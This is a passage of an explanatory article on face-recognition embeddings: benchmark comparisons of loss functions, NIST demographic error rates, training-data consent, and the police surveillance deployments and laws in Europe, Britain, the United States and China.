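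ArcFace's lead over CosFace stayed just under half a point. The people who corrected the test were also competing in it, which is a little awkward, but CosFace gained as much from the corrections as ArcFace did, so they don't seem to have favoured ArcFace over its closest rival. The 98.35% still can't be compared with other systems' scores on the original labels. The team published no corrected scores for softmax or triplets, so the table doesn't show how much of the 22-point gap would remain after the corrections.

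Wang and colleagues list a commercial system from Vocord at 91.76% on the original labels, so the label errors apparently didn't keep every system near 80%. The same system did worse than CosFace at verification, and the paper doesn't explain why it did so well in the searches.

Two other results from the ArcFace team help separate the effect of the training data from that of the loss. On Trillion-Pairs, a test with a gallery of 1.58 million photos, they kept the loss and the 100-layer network fixed and changed only the training set. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the system identified 26.6% of faces when trained on CASIA-WebFace and 81.0% when trained on 5.8 million photos.

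The other result is on IJB-C, the benchmark of photos and video frames. An ordinary 50-layer classifier had a TAR of 82.5% at a FAR of 0.01%. ArcFace reached 92.1% with the same training photos and kind of network, although the two teams may have prepared the images differently. More photos and a 100-layer network then raised ArcFace's TAR to 95.6%.

The loss accounted for a large part of the progress up to about 2018, but probably not the largest part. In tests other than MegaFace with its original labels, switching from softmax to a margin loss removed between a fifth and slightly more than half of the errors. Adding data, usually together with a deeper network, removed between two-fifths and four-fifths. On MegaFace's original labels, switching from softmax to CosFace removed about half of the failed searches and adding data removed only a sixth to a quarter, but wrong labels make that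 comparison unreliable. There is no single correct split, because the effect of data depends on how much a team adds.

### Two sceptical studies

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested whether newer losses are any better when every loss gets the same treatment. They trained 13 losses with the same network, image processing and embedding size, tuned each over 50 rounds using only training classes, and then averaged 10 runs. The table shows how often the nearest image belonged to the same class.

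| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| Softmax, normalised | 65.7% | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| CosFace | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Musgrave and colleagues called the progress since 2006 "marginal at best". That is fair for birds, where the pair loss beat both CosFace and ArcFace. It is less fair when the two are compared with triplet loss, which they beat by 3 to 6 points on all three datasets. Adding the margin to normalised softmax gained about two points on birds and cars, and half a point or less on products.

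They also explained why earlier papers had reported much bigger gains. Some had compared a new loss on a strong network with old losses on a weaker one. Many had chosen their settings using the test results. One common version of the triplet loss used only a small fraction of the triplets in each batch and a margin of 1, although the best margin was around 0.1.

None of this involved faces, so the results may not carry over. The bird experiments used 100 species for training and started from a network that could already recognise everyday objects. Face networks usually start from random weights and learn to distinguish thousands or millions of people.

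The criticisms of method apply better to face recognition. Wang and colleagues chose CosFace's margin by its accuracy on LFW and on YouTube videos, two of the benchmarks on which they reported results. The teams behind the face losses seem not to have replied directly to the criticisms. The closest thing to a test on faces is the 2021 SphereFace paper, whose results support scepticism about the differences between margins, but not about the benefit of using a margin.

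In the other study, Hermans and colleagues defend triplets. They worked on recognising pedestrians, a field called person re-identification, where most researchers thought classification worked better. They trained a 50-layer network with triplets and a similar one as a classifier. On a standard dataset of 1,501 people, the triplet network had a search score of 69.1 and the classifier had 58.1. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the classifier had trouble during training and they had to switch it to another optimisation method.

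Their results also give a reason to be cautious about such comparisons. Another team had trained the same type of network with triplets on the same dataset and scored only 41.5. The two triplet results are 28 points apart, a much larger gap than the 11 points between triplets and classification.

Hermans and colleagues didn't claim that their version of the triplet loss would work best outside person re-identification. Within that field it caught on, often alongside a classifier. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (2019) adds together a classification loss, a triplet loss and centre loss. It includes centre loss because the triplet loss depends only on the difference between two distances. With a margin of 0.3, a triplet with a same-person distance of 0.3 and a different-person distance of 0.5 has the same loss as one with distances of 1.3 and 1.5, although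 the photos of the same person are much further apart in the second. *Deep learning-based person re-identification methods* (2021) still lists the triplet loss among the most widely used in the field. For faces, *ArcFace* reports no improvement from adding triplets to its own loss.

### What NIST's tests can add

NIST runs the main independent tests of commercial algorithms, but these tests can't show how much of the progress came from the loss. Vendors submit compiled programs that NIST can run but not inspect, and the NIST (2020) report on one-to-many searches states that it "does not describe how algorithms operate". Readers therefore can't tell whether a vendor trains with triplets, a margin or something unpublished, or whose photos it trains on.

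NIST's evaluations show how accurate the products have become. In a 2010 evaluation, the recognition rate was about 90% among 1.6 million people. By February 2023, Idemia's algorithm had reached 99.88% in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC in one-to-many searches. Mugshots are much easier to recognize than Flickr photos, so these figures aren't comparable with MegaFace scores.

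The most recent results come from the vendors' own announcements. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm achieved "top performance" in NIST's one-to-many test. ROC (2025) reported "top marks" in both the one-to-one and one-to-many tests, and called its product the leading American-made one.

### Error rates by group

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019 NIST found such differences in most of the algorithms it tested. In slides from December 2025, it reported that some developers have since dealt with the problem, but that the error rates of leading algorithms generally still differ between groups. False match rates vary much more between groups than miss rates do. False matches tend to be more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions.

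For its one-to-one tests, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets one threshold per algorithm to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then compares good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The algorithm whose results NIST gives in detail, from Innovatrics, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. At those rates, searching a gallery with 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the search photo would produce an average of 0.06 false matches for the Polish men and 14 for the Nigerian women.

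The one-to-many test uses a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. With one algorithm, false alarms were about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for East European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the disparity comes from the gallery, which has nearly nine times as many East Asian women as West African women, giving East Asian women more chances for a false match. NIST also estimates false match rates adjusted for group size. These were about 60 times as high for West African women as for East European women with one algorithm, and about 4 times as high with another.

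Misses and false matches have different causes. Misses depend heavily on the photo, such as whether the exposure is too dark for someone's skin or the camera is at the wrong height. False matches between similar faces happen even with excellent photos, so better cameras won't fix them. NIST says one possible cause is too few training images of a group. Until the algorithms improve, NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, although this causes more misses for everyone.

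## How did face embeddings enter surveillance, and what rules apply?

Face searches of crowds predate FaceNet. In 2014 the company Sind tested a system that looked for five people among 22,000 football fans at Rome's Olympic Stadium, according to the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia. With embeddings, such searches need much less computation and are more accurate.

Producing a FaceNet embedding takes about 1.6 billion operations, while comparing two takes 128 subtractions, 128 multiplications and a sum. A system can therefore compare a new face with about four million stored ones using the same amount of computation it needs to produce one embedding. At 128 bytes each, embeddings for a billion faces take up 128 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. To add someone to the gallery, the system runs one photo through the network and stores the result, with no retraining, so a police force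 can make a new watchlist every morning. Upgrading the network is harder unless the new embeddings are compatible with the old ones.

In live facial recognition, software finds each face in a camera's video, computes its embedding and compares it with the embeddings of faces on the watchlist. If the distance to any of them is below the threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page also describes a tool that officers start themselves by choosing to photograph someone.

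### What the vendors have disclosed

In January 2020, NtechLab, the Russian company that beat FaceNet on MegaFace's main test, confirmed that its software was matching faces live on Moscow's network of more than 100,000 city cameras. It hasn't published the loss function behind that software, and its MegaFace score doesn't show whether the cameras run the model it tested there.

It can be hard to prove that the police used face recognition in a particular case. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police arrested him there a week later, and he said they told him that the metro's cameras had recognised him. Russian law didn't require the police to record their use of the technology, and the government didn't explicitly deny that they had used it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred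 that they had, without establishing whose software it was, and found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression.

Clearview AI, an American company, sells police a search engine for faces. It copied billions of photos from social networks and other websites, and a search returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Canadian privacy regulators, who investigated the company in 2021, reported that it turns each face into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. Clearview hasn't disclosed how it trains the network that makes these embeddings.

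Clearview's early history has a closer link to FaceNet. Kashmir Hill's book *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023) describes how the company's co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, came across OpenFace, a free face recognition program from Carnegie Mellon University that implements the FaceNet paper, including its triplet loss. Ton-That started there, but the network Clearview sells today may have nothing in common with OpenFace.

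London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses software from the Japanese company NEC, whose loss function isn't public either. Many vendors probably train with a margin-based loss, since researchers usually start with one, but this is a guess for any given product.

### Whose faces trained the networks

Researchers' own training sets are much better documented. MegaFace's photos came from Flickr users who had published them under Creative Commons licences. Those licences cover the photographer's copyright, but the people in the pictures, many of them children, hadn't agreed to be in a face recognition dataset, and most didn't know they were in one. A later MegaFace training set had 4.7 million photos of about 672,000 people. In 2019 the *New York Times* traced some of these people and found that companies had downloaded the data too. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace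 in 2020.

Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, had about 10 million photos of nearly 100,000 people, collected through web searches. Its "celebrities" included journalists and critics of surveillance. Microsoft took the dataset down in 2019, around the time of a *Financial Times* investigation into it.

By then it was too late to withdraw MS-Celeb-1M in any practical sense. ArcFace's main training set, the 5.8 million photos used for its best results, is a cleaned-up version of that dataset, and other groups had copies. The 2026 papers on FunFace and DQM-Face still compare methods trained on a set of that size and origin. Deleting the original photos also does not change networks already trained on them.

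Computer-generated faces could replace some of these photos. *DCFace* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Vec2Face* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) generate many images of people who don't exist, then train an ordinary recognition network on them. The table gives average accuracy on the same five tests, which include LFW and harder sets with profile photos and large age gaps.

| Training set | Images | Average accuracy |
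|---|---|---|
| Real photos (CASIA-WebFace) | 0.5 million | 94.6% |
| DCFace | 0.5 million | 89.6% |
| DCFace | 1.2 million | 91.2% |
| Vec2Face | 0.5 million | 92.0% |
| Vec2Face | 15 million | 93.5% |

A model trained on half a million DCFace images makes nearly twice as many errors as one trained on the real photos in CASIA-WebFace. Training on Vec2Face images instead closes about half of that gap, and using 30 times as many of them brings accuracy within about a percentage point of the real photos. But CASIA-WebFace is small by current standards, so the gap to the best systems is wider. Both generators reduce the number of real people whose photos a developer needs, but they were themselves trained on real faces, so the question of consent remains.

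### Can someone rebuild a face from its embedding?

A FaceNet embedding may not be anonymous, even though nobody can recognise a person by looking at its 128 numbers. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a second network trained to turn these embeddings back into pictures. The attacker only needed to run photos through the face recognition network and see the embeddings it produced, without access to its inner workings.

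The researchers then ran the rebuilt faces through the recognition system, with its threshold set for a FAR of 0.1%. On LFW, 95.2% matched the photo that produced the stolen embedding, and 58.1% matched a different photo of the same person, which is harder and more useful to an attacker.

A leaked gallery of embeddings could let someone impersonate the people in it, and unlike a password, a face is hard to change. An embedding can identify someone even if the face is never reconstructed, because anyone with the same network can compare it with the embedding of a named photo.

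### Croydon and Detroit

The Met ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, with cameras fixed in the street instead of mounted on vans. More than 470,000 people passed them. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) attributes 173 arrests to the cameras, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned.

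The Home Office adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. It gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, so it is unclear how much the cameras contributed. The arrests are better evidence, although some of the people arrested might have been caught without the cameras.

False alerts in London are rare. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned about 3.1 million faces and got 2,077 alerts, of which it counted 10 as false. Eight of the 10 involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, as the Met pointed out, but the pattern is what you would expect from NIST's tests.

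Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how a face search can go wrong after the software returns its results. In 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police used a dim, blurry frame from the security video to search a database that included driving licence photos. Their software had components from NEC and Rank One Computing (now ROC). The results included an old licence photo of Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, it was only the ninth-best match.

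An examiner picked Williams from the list. The resulting report carried a warning that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detroit detectives then showed a line-up of six photos, including his, to a security contractor, who chose him. She hadn't seen the theft and had only watched the same video. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

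The algorithm wrongly ranked a stranger so high, though the photo was so poor that a good match was unlikely. A distance threshold might have rejected the match, but investigators often ask for a list of the nearest faces regardless of distance, so the list always has somebody on it. The most serious mistakes came afterwards. The line-up only tested whether a second person thought that Williams resembled the man in the video. The software had picked him for that same resemblance, so the line-up was not independent evidence. Nobody checked where he had been on the day of the theft.

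Detroit settled in 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They also agreed to review cases going back to 2017.

### The EU's ban and Italy's exception

The EU's AI Act bans systems that build or expand face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, which is how Clearview built its gallery. It also bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

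A country must pass its own law to use the exceptions. A court or an independent authority must also approve each use, within 24 hours in an emergency. Searching recorded video is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and attaches conditions.

In 2021, Italy's privacy regulator blocked SARI Real Time, a live system that would have compared passers-by with up to 10,000 stored faces, ruling that its design amounted to indiscriminate mass surveillance (Biometric Update, *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*). Police kept using SARI for searches that aren't live, according to the University of Oxford's AI Justice Atlas (2026).

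The Italian government approved a decree on live facial recognition on 4 August 2026. A week earlier, a European Commission spokesperson had reminded Italy of the ban, calling it "a clear prohibition", Eunews (2026) reported. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, the draft lets police scan public places to prevent specific threats or to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A public prosecutor must authorise each operation and name the area and the people sought. The authorisation lasts up to 15 days and can be extended by another 15. Police must build a separate database for each purpose.

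Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) describes checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, whereas Il Sole 24 Ore mentions only the prosecutor for live use. The difference matters because Italian prosecutors also direct investigations.

The draft also has a loophole. If police scan faces without permission, they must stop and delete everything except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis", but the draft doesn't list those bases. The privacy regulator had warned in July that such an exception would substantially weaken the safeguards, and had asked for the law to specify the cases.

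The rules took effect on 30 September, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026), a summary of a report by the news site Fanpage. They gave police legal permission, but there is no documented case yet of police using it, although McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, called the change a deployment the next day. Italy also has a moratorium on facial recognition in public places, which parliament has extended to the end of 2027, as the campaign network Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026) announced in March. The moratorium has an exception for police work, so it can coexist with these rules.

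The distinction between live and later searches may mean little in practice, as stadiums show. IrpiMedia found that the software at the Olympic Stadium could compare a suspect's face with those of all the spectators after a crime. The Interior Ministry suspended that system in 2025, when the regulator challenged it, but the new decree may give it a legal basis. Such a search isn't "real-time", but the system still has to capture everyone's face. It differs from a live search only in when the system runs the comparison, a step that takes relatively little computation.

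### Britain, the United States and China

Britain has no specific law on police use of face recognition, so forces rely on common law and on data protection, human rights and equality rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras.

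On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law that would allow police to use facial recognition only when intelligence suggests that wanted people may be in the area. An independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, and police systems would need independent tests for bias. A separate legal code would cover shops and other businesses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets these out as high-level proposals, so the existing mix of rules still applies until Parliament acts. Meanwhile, the government is tripling the number of vans with live facial recognition.

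The United States has no general federal law on police use of face recognition, and state laws vary widely. Maine bans most government use, with exceptions for serious crimes. Maryland doesn't let police rely on a match as their only grounds for an arrest. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has affected companies the most. It requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue if it doesn't. The act doesn't cover state and local police.

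The ACLU used that law against Clearview. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop giving most private businesses nationwide access to its database, and to stop doing business in Illinois, including with police forces, for five years. A separate class action was settled in 2025. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the people whose faces it had collected got a claim to 23% of the company's value. That claim was worth about $52 million at the time, but what they receive depends on how well Clearview does.

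Neither settlement shut Clearview down, and American police still use it. European regulators took stronger formal action. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but the company argues that it does no business in the EU and that EU law doesn't apply to it. It won on similar grounds in Britain in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back.

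China's rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. Businesses generally need separate consent to process a face, and can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would work as well. The rules ban face recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. Anyone storing the faces of 100,000 people has to register with the authorities. In public places, operators may install face recognition only where public security requires it, and must put up signs. This condition restrains companies more than the state, which decides what public security requires. The rules also exempt research and the training of algorithms, so they don't address the kind of objection people raised to MegaFace.

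### Would better accuracy settle the argument?

The best argument for police use is that it can replace stops based on vague descriptions, which are intrusive and have their own record of bias. No officer can remember thousands of wanted faces, but a camera can pick one wanted person out of a crowd, so officers can leave everybody else alone. The Met immediately deletes the embeddings of people who don't match, and an officer checks each alert before acting on it. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, puts live recognition in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA.

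Civil liberties groups answer that police don't take fingerprints from everyone who walks down a street. In Croydon the system measured more than 470,000 faces, nearly all of them of people not suspected of anything. People can avoid being tracked through their phones by leaving them at home, but they have no similar way to avoid face recognition. Some will stay away from demonstrations if they think cameras can name everyone there, and a government can add protesters to a watchlist without changing the technology. Glukhin's case suggests this worry is realistic.

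A system that British police use every day also shows evidence of bias. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the algorithm that searches custody photos. At one setting, the algorithm produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs had raised the match threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed this after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office now has a replacement that it describes as highly accurate and without bias. Forces can start using it in 2027.

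If the replacement works as described, it will remove much of this objection. Better algorithms reduce wrongful matches, so police stop or investigate fewer innocent people. But they can't prevent a repeat of what happened to Williams after the search, and they may make one more likely, because officers who rarely see the software make a mistake have less reason to doubt it.

The objection to tracking gets stronger as face recognition becomes more accurate. Glukhin objected to the police correctly identifying and finding him. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. They stopped the other 79 without arresting them for a breach, and if all the matches were correct, a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented those stops. Readers will disagree about whether the seven arrests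 justified them.

A network that can recognise small, blurred or half-turned faces makes more existing cameras useful for tracking people. The case for police use is strongest when the watchlist is short and limited to people wanted for serious crimes, but better accuracy does not keep the list short.
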